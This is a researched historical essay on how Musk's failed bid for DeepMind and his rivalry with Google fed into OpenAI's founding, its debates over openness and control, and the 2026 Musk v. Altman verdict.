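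The date of the quarrel matters because Isaacson links it to Musk's reaction to the sale. Straight after describing the party, he writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Business Insider made the link firmer, writing that Musk approached Hassabis "in the aftermath of the encounter". If the quarrel took place in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale, it cannot have prompted an attempt to stop it.

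Musk could have learned from conversations before December 2013 that Page did not share his fears about AI. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page "almost obsessively" from 2012, and Jin's sources remembered Musk telling associates that Page was the wrong person to oversee it. But there is less evidence for these conversations than for the party, since they took place in private and most of what is known about them comes from Musk.

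| Claim | How well it stands | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk tried to acquire DeepMind in late 2013 and Hassabis turned him down | Well supported | Unnamed people familiar with the talks, Musk's biographer, and Mallaby, who gives Hassabis's reason |
| Page called Musk a speciesist at a party in Napa in 2015 | Well supported, though the biography has 2013 | Party guests; Musk's testimony agrees on the word and the year but not the place |
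| Nosek helped to look for money, and he and Musk called Hassabis from a closet | One side | Probably Musk, through his biographer; his lawyers repeated most of it |
| No formal proposal reached DeepMind's board | One side | Unnamed people familiar with the talks |
| Musk offered to pay in Tesla shares | One side | One unnamed source of Olson's |
| How much money Musk and Nosek sought, whom they asked, and which of them began it | Unknown | Nobody |

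## How the failed attempt fed into the founding of OpenAI

After Google bought DeepMind, Musk looked for other ways to limit Google's power over AI. He hosted dinners about countering Google and making AI safer, and in May 2015 he met privately with President Obama and urged him to regulate the technology. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but he did not expect the president to act. By the end of May, Sam Altman had also proposed to Musk a rival laboratory, which became OpenAI.

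### From Altman's email to the incorporation

Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and had been worrying about AI independently of Musk. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The *Complaint* quotes the post and says that Altman and Musk began drafting an open letter that spring to ask the US government to regulate AI. Hassabis heard about the letter and wrote to Musk in April. Musk replied that regulation could help AI in the long term, because an accident in an unregulated field might lead to a ban on research. Five days after first writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk was to be a member and offered SpaceX as the venue.

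On 25 May Altman emailed Musk to say he had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid as if they worked at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

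Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a catalogue of the trial exhibits, summarises. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a first-class requirement. It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would govern it. Musk would visit about once a month, or at least support the project in public to help with recruiting. Altman proposed holding the letter about regulation until the laboratory was running. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

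Some histories start the story later, at a dinner in Silicon Valley. Big Think's extract from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* places the idea for OpenAI at a dinner at the Rosewood hotel, which Metz and colleagues date to a few weeks after Musk's quarrel with Page in July 2015. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman decided to found the laboratory at a "small dinner in Palo Alto", probably the same occasion. By then the two men had already agreed on its mission, size and form of governance, so the dinner can only have developed a plan at least several weeks old.

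The safety board met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk thought the board was worthless, and his lawyers later called it a "façade" meant to slow regulation. DeepMind's founders had demanded a safety board as a condition of the sale in 2013, long before there was a letter to head off. The announcement came suspiciously soon after Hassabis heard about the letter, but the letter affected at most when the board met.

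The board's only meeting took place three months after Musk saw Obama and seven weeks after he wrote "Agree on all", so it may have made him more determined to found a competitor, but it cannot have given him the idea. Isaacson describes the meeting first, then writes "So Musk began hosting" his dinners, then moves on to Obama and finally to Altman. A reader would conclude from this order that the board's failure drove Musk to found a competitor.

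According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him". Musk was already planning a rival laboratory when he attended the meeting, so he did not get the idea there, but he did hear DeepMind's plans as a prospective competitor. Google later used his support for other AI projects as a reason to drop the board, so his plans for OpenAI may have contributed more to the board's end than the board's failure contributed to OpenAI's founding.

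In November Musk and Altman settled the structure. Altman proposed a nonprofit called YC AI, and Musk objected that it sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. In another email that month Musk proposed an independent charity called "Freemind", which he liked because the name suggested "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also told Greg Brockman, a software engineer whom Altman had recruited, that the planned $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

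### An answer to Google

Musk and Altman designed OpenAI as Google's opposite in three respects: it would be a nonprofit, it would publish its technology, and no single owner would control it. Musk's lawyers describe it in almost those terms in the complaint, but in 2015 and 2016 he was less committed to each of them than the lawyers suggest.

Altman proposed the nonprofit, and Musk had doubts about it before the launch. On 20 November 2015 he wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp" (an ordinary American company) "with a parallel nonprofit". He soon accepted a pure charity. But in December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it lacked urgency and DeepMind was moving fast. In his legal complaint, Musk says that Brockman and others raised the idea of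 a for-profit in 2017, but omits that he had already questioned the structure twice.

The promise of openness was qualified from the start. In June 2015 Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, or publish for anyone to use and modify. Musk's lawyers quote a certificate of incorporation that says OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The Verge quotes a certificate with the same date that says "distribute" instead of "open source". That version also says OpenAI will ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", a phrase Altman used in a draft charter in 2018, so it may be a later amendment. Either way, "when applicable" gave OpenAI considerable discretion over what to release.

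The case for openness was that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few run by big corporations, because they could check one another. Musk and Altman had reached this conclusion over dinner. On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email from someone who disagreed, warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be "actually very dangerous". The sender's name is redacted in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, but the sender is generally thought to be Hassabis.

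Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the argument of an essay that the sender had linked to. If an AI system begins to improve very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then giving everyone the designs would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one first, leaving no time for rival systems to restrain it. The disagreement was therefore largely about how quickly AI would improve. Musk's checks and balances might work if AI improves gradually and many developers stay roughly level, but publishing the designs removes a safeguard if one system can pull far ahead in a short time.

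Sutskever largely accepted the objection. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the results. He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" less than a month after the launch, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange within days of his lawsuit.

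Spreading control was the part of OpenAI's design that most closely addressed Musk's stated fear. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power must be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." But the June plan would have let five people decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was not obvious. Altman also wanted a safety board to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous, and later proposed having the bylaws require the board's consent. This resembled what DeepMind's founders had wanted from Google, but OpenAI had no parent company that could overrule it.

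### Page, Altman and Sutskever

Musk told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI exists because Page did not take AI safety seriously. This fairly describes Musk's own motives, but OpenAI had other causes. Altman had the idea for the laboratory, approached Musk and wrote the plan. Altman's email of 25 May is about beating Google and does not mention Page. He had been writing publicly about the danger of AI since 2014, and his fear that a powerful company would build AGI first did not depend on anything Page had said to Musk.

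But Altman might not have managed it alone. In a February 2023 text message quoted by Fortune (2026), he told Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." He was asking Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so he had reason to be generous, but Musk's donations support the claim. Musk gave more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, and was the largest donor in both years. According to Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. Over the nonprofit's whole history, his share was much smaller. Other donors gave more than $90 million, over twice as much as he did, and the total was far below $1 billion.

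Musk also helped recruit Sutskever, one of the two students Google had hired along with Hinton. In pretrial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, Hassabis and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Sutskever. Musk's lawyers claim that a call from Musk on the day of the announcement persuaded Sutskever to join. The emails from that day neither confirm nor rule this out. In them, Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Shortly afterwards, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. Altman had also heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer.

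The failed attempt to buy DeepMind influenced the founding of OpenAI mainly through Musk. In the published emails from 2015, he and Altman treat DeepMind as the competitor to beat, but neither mentions Musk's attempt to buy it. If Musk had succeeded, he would have had little reason to fund a rival. By the time Altman wrote to him, he had already spent a year and a half looking for a way to counter Google, and he agreed to the plan in a single line.

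In 2013 Musk wanted to keep DeepMind away from Page, but by February 2016 he was writing that DeepMind itself was causing him "extreme mental stress" and would be "really bad news" if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The reviewer of Mallaby's book dates Musk's dislike of Hassabis to 2014, after Hassabis had turned him down. Mallaby adds that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had worked on.

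Some of this looks like wounded pride. But there was also a real disagreement, because Hassabis did think AI would be safest if the best researchers worked on it in a single team. Mallaby's harshest judgment is that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. That is hard to reconcile with his helping to found and fund another laboratory within the year.

### Musk and control of OpenAI

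Hassabis had told Musk in 2013 that he lacked the computers, and by 2017 OpenAI had the same problem. Sutskever wrote to Musk that July that the laboratory had 600 GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000. Musk and his co-founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

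OpenAI (2024) published many of the resulting emails in December of that year. It was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and chose what to print, but the emails are consistent with the trial exhibits. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman were more worried about the board than the shares, since a table they proposed in September gave him 51.2% and each of the other three founders about 11%. In August, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, had told him that they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, which he found "very annoying".

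In September he offered a compromise. He would appoint four directors and the other founders three, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". This would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members and his influence fell to about 25%. He wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against his side, "we should probably lose".

But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new member, so he could have stayed in control for as long as he liked despite his promise to give up power.

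On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. They reminded him that he was afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said that they shared this fear and that it would therefore be a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that they should either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

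OpenAI argues that Musk wanted a for-profit as long as he could run it, and sued after others built one successfully without him. Musk's lawyers argued that he had insisted on something "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives fuller notes of the call they were quoting. Musk had asked how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A B-corp here means a company with a public purpose that can still make a profit. He wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form, which partly supports his lawyers, but he clearly did not object to a for-profit as such.

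Musk's co-founders were not entirely open with him either. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He added that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI says that nobody lied to Musk, because Brockman was considering a demand from Musk that Brockman never accepted. Even if so, Musk had some reason to feel deceived by what followed.

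Musk then tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and soon afterwards he endorsed a suggestion that it attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Hassabis had chosen Google for much the same reason, that a small laboratory needed a rich parent. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported OpenAI's public explanation, that he wanted to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla. This was true but incomplete, since he had told the founders that he intended to build AGI at Tesla.

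Musk's fear of DeepMind was almost certainly sincere. He expressed it for years in private emails, when he had no lawsuit to win, and in December 2018 he was still telling OpenAI's founders that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". But his behaviour in 2017 counts against the idea that he objected to concentrated power in general. He had sought control of DeepMind in 2013, and in 2017 he sought control of OpenAI, then proposed putting it inside a company he ran. The best contrary evidence is the 2015 plan, in which he accepted one seat among five and gave tens of millions of dollars without receiving any shares. He seems to have been willing to share control while OpenAI was a small charity, and much less willing once it seemed that it might build AGI.

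### The verdict and the race

The federal court ruled against Musk in May 2026, KQED reported. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, or whether there had been a binding promise. The jury also did not have to decide whether Musk had founded OpenAI to prevent a monopoly on AGI or to have a laboratory of his own.

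Whatever Musk's motive, the founding of OpenAI ended Hassabis's hope of gathering the best developers in one project. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable, but the reviewer doubts this, citing Mallaby's account of how Musk and Altman started one. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 then made it much harder for any company to move slowly, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that OpenAI, which he had helped to found because he feared what Google would do with AI, may have sped up the race.
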